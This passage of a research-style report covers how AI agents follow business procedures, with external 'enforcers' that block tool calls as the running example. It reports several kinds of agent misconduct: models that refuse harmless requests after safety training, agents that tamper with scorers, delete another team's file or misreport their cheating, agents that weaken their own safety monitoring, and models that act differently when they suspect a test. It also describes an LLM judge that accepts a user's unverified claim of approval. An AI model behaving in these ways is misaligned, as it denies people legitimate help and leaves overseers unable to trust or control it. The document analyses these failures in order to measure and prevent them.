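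The training methods are hard to compare because GRPO used 1,000 training requests and the others used 30. Latif and colleagues also trained each version only once, and the final test changed both the requests and the way the model sampled its responses. In two further tests that always took the model's most likely next token, GRPO was 3 points worse than the untrained model in one and 5.5 points better in the other. There is stronger evidence that the pull toward the starting weights helps. ESPG's rate of unsafe responses was 3.8 percentage points lower than that of plain evolution strategies (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.1).

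The test contained only harmful requests, so some of ESPG's improvement could have come from refusing more requests of every kind. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In this method, a model writes a safety guideline from a few examples of harmful and harmless requests, then improves it using its own mistakes. The model answers training requests with the guideline in its prompt. The researchers keep the correct responses and fine-tune the model to give them without the guideline. Training therefore matches the test, where the guideline is also absent.

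The table shows results on WildJailbreak, whose harmless requests resemble attempts to trick the model.

| Model | Condition | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained, no guideline | 48.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained, guideline in prompt | 95.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained, no guideline | 90.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained, no guideline | 52.4% | 3.8% |
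| Qwen3-14B | Untrained, guideline in prompt | 92.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Trained, no guideline | 94.3% | 19.1% |

The models kept most of the safety gain without the guideline, but they became much too ready to refuse. When the guideline was in the prompt, they could distinguish requests they should refuse from those they should answer. Training seems to have transferred the tendency to refuse more completely than the judgment about when to refuse. In one case, the trained 8B model reasoned that a request for a story was acceptable and then refused it.

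Using more training examples made the models even safer, but refusals of harmless requests rose sharply beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look less like attacks, the 8B model's refusals rose only from 2.8% to 4.4%. After training to follow an enforcer's rules, the shop's agent might similarly turn away impostors reliably but also refuse honest customers whose cases look unusual, such as someone who has just changed address. A withdrawal test that counted only violations would not detect these mistaken refusals.

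### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

These experiments all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published evidence that this assumption can fail. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

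The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this belief reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., October 2025) trained a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, when it thought it was being evaluated and to leave them out otherwise. Adjusting the model's internal activity could make it behave as if deployed even when the prompt contained a sign of testing. The researchers trained this harmless habit deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces habits that depend on whether a model thinks it is being evaluated.

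The effect of suspecting a test depends on why an agent breaks a procedural rule. An agent that forgets to log a case will probably forget whether or not it suspects a test. The suspicion matters more when the rule conflicts with something training has rewarded, such as closing cases quickly. An enforcer could make the problem worse, because its messages are a reliable sign of supervision. An agent trained with an enforcer might learn to verify customers only when those messages appear.

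A shop can reduce this risk by running the withdrawal test on a copy of its systems with real past cases. During the test, the enforcer should only record the calls it would have blocked, so that the agent sees no sign in the conversation that it is being checked.

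## Evidence from compliance benchmarks and agents in use

An enforcer's workload depends on how often a model breaks the rules without one, which is U0 in the comparison of trained and untrained models. Several research groups have built benchmarks that estimate this rate. The scores go out of date within months and depend heavily on what the researchers count as a rule.

### Turning a manual into a test

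Li and colleagues published SOPBench in March 2025 under its original name, AgentOrca. It builds test cases from single actions, such as scheduling a driving test, each with conditions that the agent must check using specific tools. An action may require one condition, all of several, any one of several, or a chain of conditions in a fixed order. The researchers vary which conditions hold, and a language model writes a case to match. If an applicant is old enough and has passed the knowledge test but wants an invalid time slot, the agent should not book the test. To pass, an agent must never take an action whose conditions are unmet, must leave the database in the same state as a reference program would, and must make every required check before the action that depends on it.

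On the 663 tasks, GPT-4o passed 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, was tested only on the healthcare tasks and passed 92% of them, compared with 74% for GPT-4o and 39% for Sonnet. These models are now old, but the size of o1's lead suggests that reasoning before acting helps models a lot in following procedures.

Another benchmark, *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), has almost the same name but uses messier documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote procedures for ten kinds of industrial work, along with the data and tools for each, and human experts checked the results. The researchers then made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant background, outdated alternatives and redundant tools. An agent that simply called tools completed 27% of the 1,811 tasks, and one that wrote out its reasoning between calls completed 48%. When agents had many more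 tools than they needed, they called a wrong one almost every time. This supports removing tools like waive_fee from the refund agent's list, at least for models of that generation.

Both benchmarks needed a lot of human work. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates most of it. Its software picks out related passages of a manual, and GPT-5.4 writes a scenario from them. In one scenario, an employee asks for a monitor that the company has in stock, so the agent must not order a new one. GPT-5.4 then writes a list of checks on the trace, such as "no call to create_purchase_order". Independently, it writes a model of the procedure, which specifies what must be true before each tool runs and what the tool changes.

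A solver like the one in Agent-C searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the model disagree. If a trace passes every check but breaks a precondition in the model, a check may be missing. If a trace obeys the model but fails a single check, that check may be too strict. A language model proposes repairs for up to five rounds. Of 703 generated cases, 285 remained after this process and a final human review. The main risk is that GPT-5.4 misreads the manual the same way twice, so the solver finds no disagreement. The researchers inspected every case that passed automatically and found no such error.

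Anand and colleagues ran six models five times on each task, and none reached very high compliance. Customer service tasks based on τ²-bench were the hardest, although their manuals were fairly short. The airline policy has 1,313 words and 14 tools, while an easier manual on cabin safety has 16,644 words and 148 tools. They attribute this to the τ²-bench tools, which are harder to use correctly. A short policy, such as a shop's two-page refund policy, may therefore still be hard for an agent to follow.

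### Right outcomes in regulated work

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, covers legally regulated customer service, with 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. One task uses Regulation E, a US banking rule. When a customer reports an error by phone, a bank that wants written confirmation must say so during the call and give an address. An agent that files the dispute but leaves this out produces the same database record as one that follows the rule.

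The researchers turned the regulations into 53 rule cards, each linking a legal requirement to the evidence a trace should contain. A program checks the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks what the agent told the customer. A run fails on procedure if either finds a violation.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure | Right outcome, wrong procedure |
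|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| **All runs** | 69.3% | 13.8% | 55.5% |

Four out of five runs with the right outcome broke at least one rule. In banking, agents got the outcome right 94.3% of the time but got both the outcome and the procedure right only 5.7% of the time. The ranking of the models is less certain, because only six of the 21 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. The table leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do much better.

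Errors by the judge probably don't explain the low scores. The judge agreed with an expert on 88% of 120 traces that the researchers had used to develop it. The published rates imply that the expert passed 27 traces and the judge passed 33, so the judge was slightly too lenient. However, the reviewers were software engineers, not lawyers, and a run fails if it misses any item, however minor.

Most of the violations concern what the agent said, so they fall outside procedural compliance when it is defined as a property of tool calls. Of the 466 runs with the right outcome and the wrong procedure, 329 failed only the judge's part of the test. If only the program's checks counted, 445 of the 840 runs (53%) would have passed on both outcome and procedure. An enforcer that inspects only tool calls would miss faults such as a missing disclosure or a misleading promise.

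CXBench already enforces one part of the procedure, so even the 53% is not a pure measure of U0. The agent can only draft a request, and the harness submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. Yu and colleagues compared this control with a mode in which GPT-5.4 may submit requests itself. The share of runs that passed on both counts fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but most of that fall came from checks that apply only to submission. Without those checks, the rate was 18.3%, and the difference from 20.8% could easily be due to chance. They also say that both modes used the same recorded traces and that they did not rerun the agent. If so, the comparison shows how the scoring works, not how an agent behaves when it can submit requests itself.

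Unguarded models have done far better on other policies, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on τ-bench's retail rules in the tests by Kamath and colleagues. A shop can't infer its own violation rate from any of these benchmarks, but it can expect violations that a check of the final database would miss.

### Skipped steps, wrong order and forbidden actions

Skipped steps are harder for an enforcer to prevent than forbidden or premature calls, because it can act on a skipped step only by refusing a later call.

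Omissions also seem to be the most common problem. Anand and colleagues sorted the 10,895 failed checks in their experiment by cause, and 76% involved a call that the agent never made. This figure probably makes omissions look somewhat more common than they are, since one missing call can fail several checks. If the refund agent never verifies the customer, it fails both a check that requires verification and a check that verification comes before payment. The percentage also depends on how many checks require a call and how many forbid one.

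An enforcer could catch many omissions by blocking a later action that depends on the skipped step. Weaker models, for example, often changed data before looking anything up. Qwen3.6 never did this on the airline and retail tasks, where it was also the best of the six models. An enforcer could refuse any change until the agent has made the relevant lookup, so that the requirement becomes a rule about the order of steps.

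Ordering errors were much more common in Elkoussy and Perez's arithmetic tasks, although many probably came from harmless batching. In CXBench, 137 runs with the right outcome failed the program's checks, and 47 of them failed the same ordering rule in the insurance tasks. A team that finds such a pattern in its own traces could fix much of the problem with one precondition.

How often agents take forbidden actions depends more on circumstances. Kamath and colleagues saw more of these actions when customers pushed for them, and Shen and colleagues saw more when a long conversation separated the rule from the action. Li and colleagues also found that compliance fell when users tried to talk the agent out of a rule.

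### Cheating is a different problem

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, which shows that rates can differ widely between models from the same company.

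Cheating here means passing the test by a shortcut without doing the job properly, such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. Some cheating also breaks a procedure. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. If the company's manual required permission and a report, the agent took a forbidden action and skipped a step.

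An agent can break a procedure without cheating, for example by forgetting to log a refund. It can also cheat while its trace satisfies every formal rule. If the enforcer refuses to close a case until log_case has succeeded, the agent can write "done" in every field, so that the trace contains the required call but the log is useless. An enforcer may therefore help even a model that rarely cheats, by catching honest mistakes, but a model that cheats often may find ways to satisfy it without doing the work.

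The rate also depends on the task. The Decoder reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks. The institute counted both workarounds and explicitly prohibited actions as cheating. It also found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, so a team should rely on the trace that its harness records rather than ask the agent what it did.

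Clearer instructions reduce cheating, but not reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. Agents also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, which suggests that listing forbidden methods can push an agent toward unlisted ones.

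In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, so an enforcer should run where the agent has no permission to change it.

### Enforcers that companies can buy

Google sells an enforcer of this kind. Its semantic governance policies, still in preview in November 2026, run outside the agent and use a language model as the judge. According to Google Cloud, a gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model. If the response proposes a tool call, the gateway sends the judge the call, the conversation and the company's rules, which staff write in plain English. One sample rule forbids automatic refunds above $75. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and obeys the rules. If the call fails either test, the gateway replaces it with a denial message and the tool never runs.

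Staff can change a rule without changing any code, but the verdicts are less predictable than a program's. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Google engineer who warns that verdicts may vary and recommends using the policies alongside other controls. Google's guidance also advises exact limits, since the judge handles "$50" better than "reasonable".

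A more serious weakness for procedures is that the judge can accept a user's unverified claim that a required step was completed. In one of Google's own examples, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user writes that a manager has approved the budget, and the judge allows the campaign because, according to Google Cloud, the conversation documents the approval. Nothing in the example confirms that the manager agreed. That may be acceptable when the user is an employee who would lose their job for lying. If the shop's judge worked the same way, an impostor might get a refund by writing that another agent had already completed the identity check. For that rule, the shop should use a deterministic check that looks for a successful result from verify_identity.

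The product also acts only when the model proposes a tool call. It cannot make an agent give a customer a required notice, such as the one in CXBench's Regulation E task. It can stop an agent from ending a conversation without logging the case only if the developer requires the agent to end conversations through a tool call.

According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the engine cannot evaluate responses streamed word by word, so a developer has to turn streaming off. The sample configuration sets `failOpen` to false, which should block requests when the engine fails. Staff can also use a dry-run mode, in which the judge logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. This mode is close to the recording-only enforcer that a withdrawal test needs.

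Google's documentation gives no error rates or typical delays, although developers can measure the delay of each request. In a sample log entry, checking a single refund call used 1,859 tokens, nearly all of them input. At that rate, checking the four calls in the shop's refund procedure would take about 7,400 tokens, and longer conversations would take more because the judge reads the history each time. The rule in the sample concerned the length of an order number, which a line of code could check with almost no computation.

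Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from November 2026, describes an engine in the company's Foundry platform that combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgments by language models to check agents as they run. A shop could use a fixed rule for the identity check and a language model for vaguer requirements, such as treating customers politely.

Foundry also has a compliance dashboard, but it mostly tracks policies on how a company has set up its agents, such as which models and tools are approved, which outside addresses agents may contact, and whether the required safety controls are in place. An agent could meet all of these requirements and still pay a customer before checking who they are.

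Microsoft is more open about the limits of a separate product, its Agent Governance Toolkit. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit can block a forbidden file deletion but does not detect made-up content in a permitted call. It also does not connect individually permitted actions that together do harm, the problem FORGE's graph addresses.

### What the record of a deployed agent leaves open

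Companies that use these products could eventually publish far more data than any benchmark. But a deployed agent usually has a trained model, a written policy in its prompt, a restricted set of tools and an enforcer together. Its record covers only T1 in the comparison of trained and untrained models. If the shop's agent goes six months without an unverified refund, the shop does not know whether the model learned the rule, the model followed the policy in its prompt, or the enforcer blocked every attempt.

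The enforcer's log helps with part of this, because it records what the model tried to do. But a small number of blocks could mean either that the model rarely proposes bad calls or that the rules fail to recognize them. The log also can't separate the effect of the model's training from that of its prompt, and Kouremetis's experiment shows that a prompt can have a large effect. A company that adopted a new model and a stricter prompt in the same week could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the prompt. Liu's deployment with financial advisors has a similar problem, since the assistant's design changed along with its training.

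Comparing models on a benchmark does not isolate the effect of training either. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon differ in much more than whether Google trained them not to cheat, so the gap between 62.8% and 8.0% is not a measure of what that training achieved.

User reports have other gaps. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model labeled 43% of them as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 7% as unauthorized access, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and no one can calculate a failure rate from the complaints without knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble. People also report problems they notice, such as a deleted folder. A customer who received the right refund has no reason to complain that the agent skipped the identity check.

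A company could learn more by randomly assigning its own cases to two copies of the same agent, one with the enforcer blocking calls and one with it in dry-run mode. Any difference in violations and completed tasks would come from enforcement. To measure the effect of training as well, the company would need a second pair of copies that use the model from before training. The dry-run copies would actually break rules, so the experiment suits rules whose violation would do little harm, such as Google's sample rule on which carrier should deliver parcels in the United States and which in Europe.
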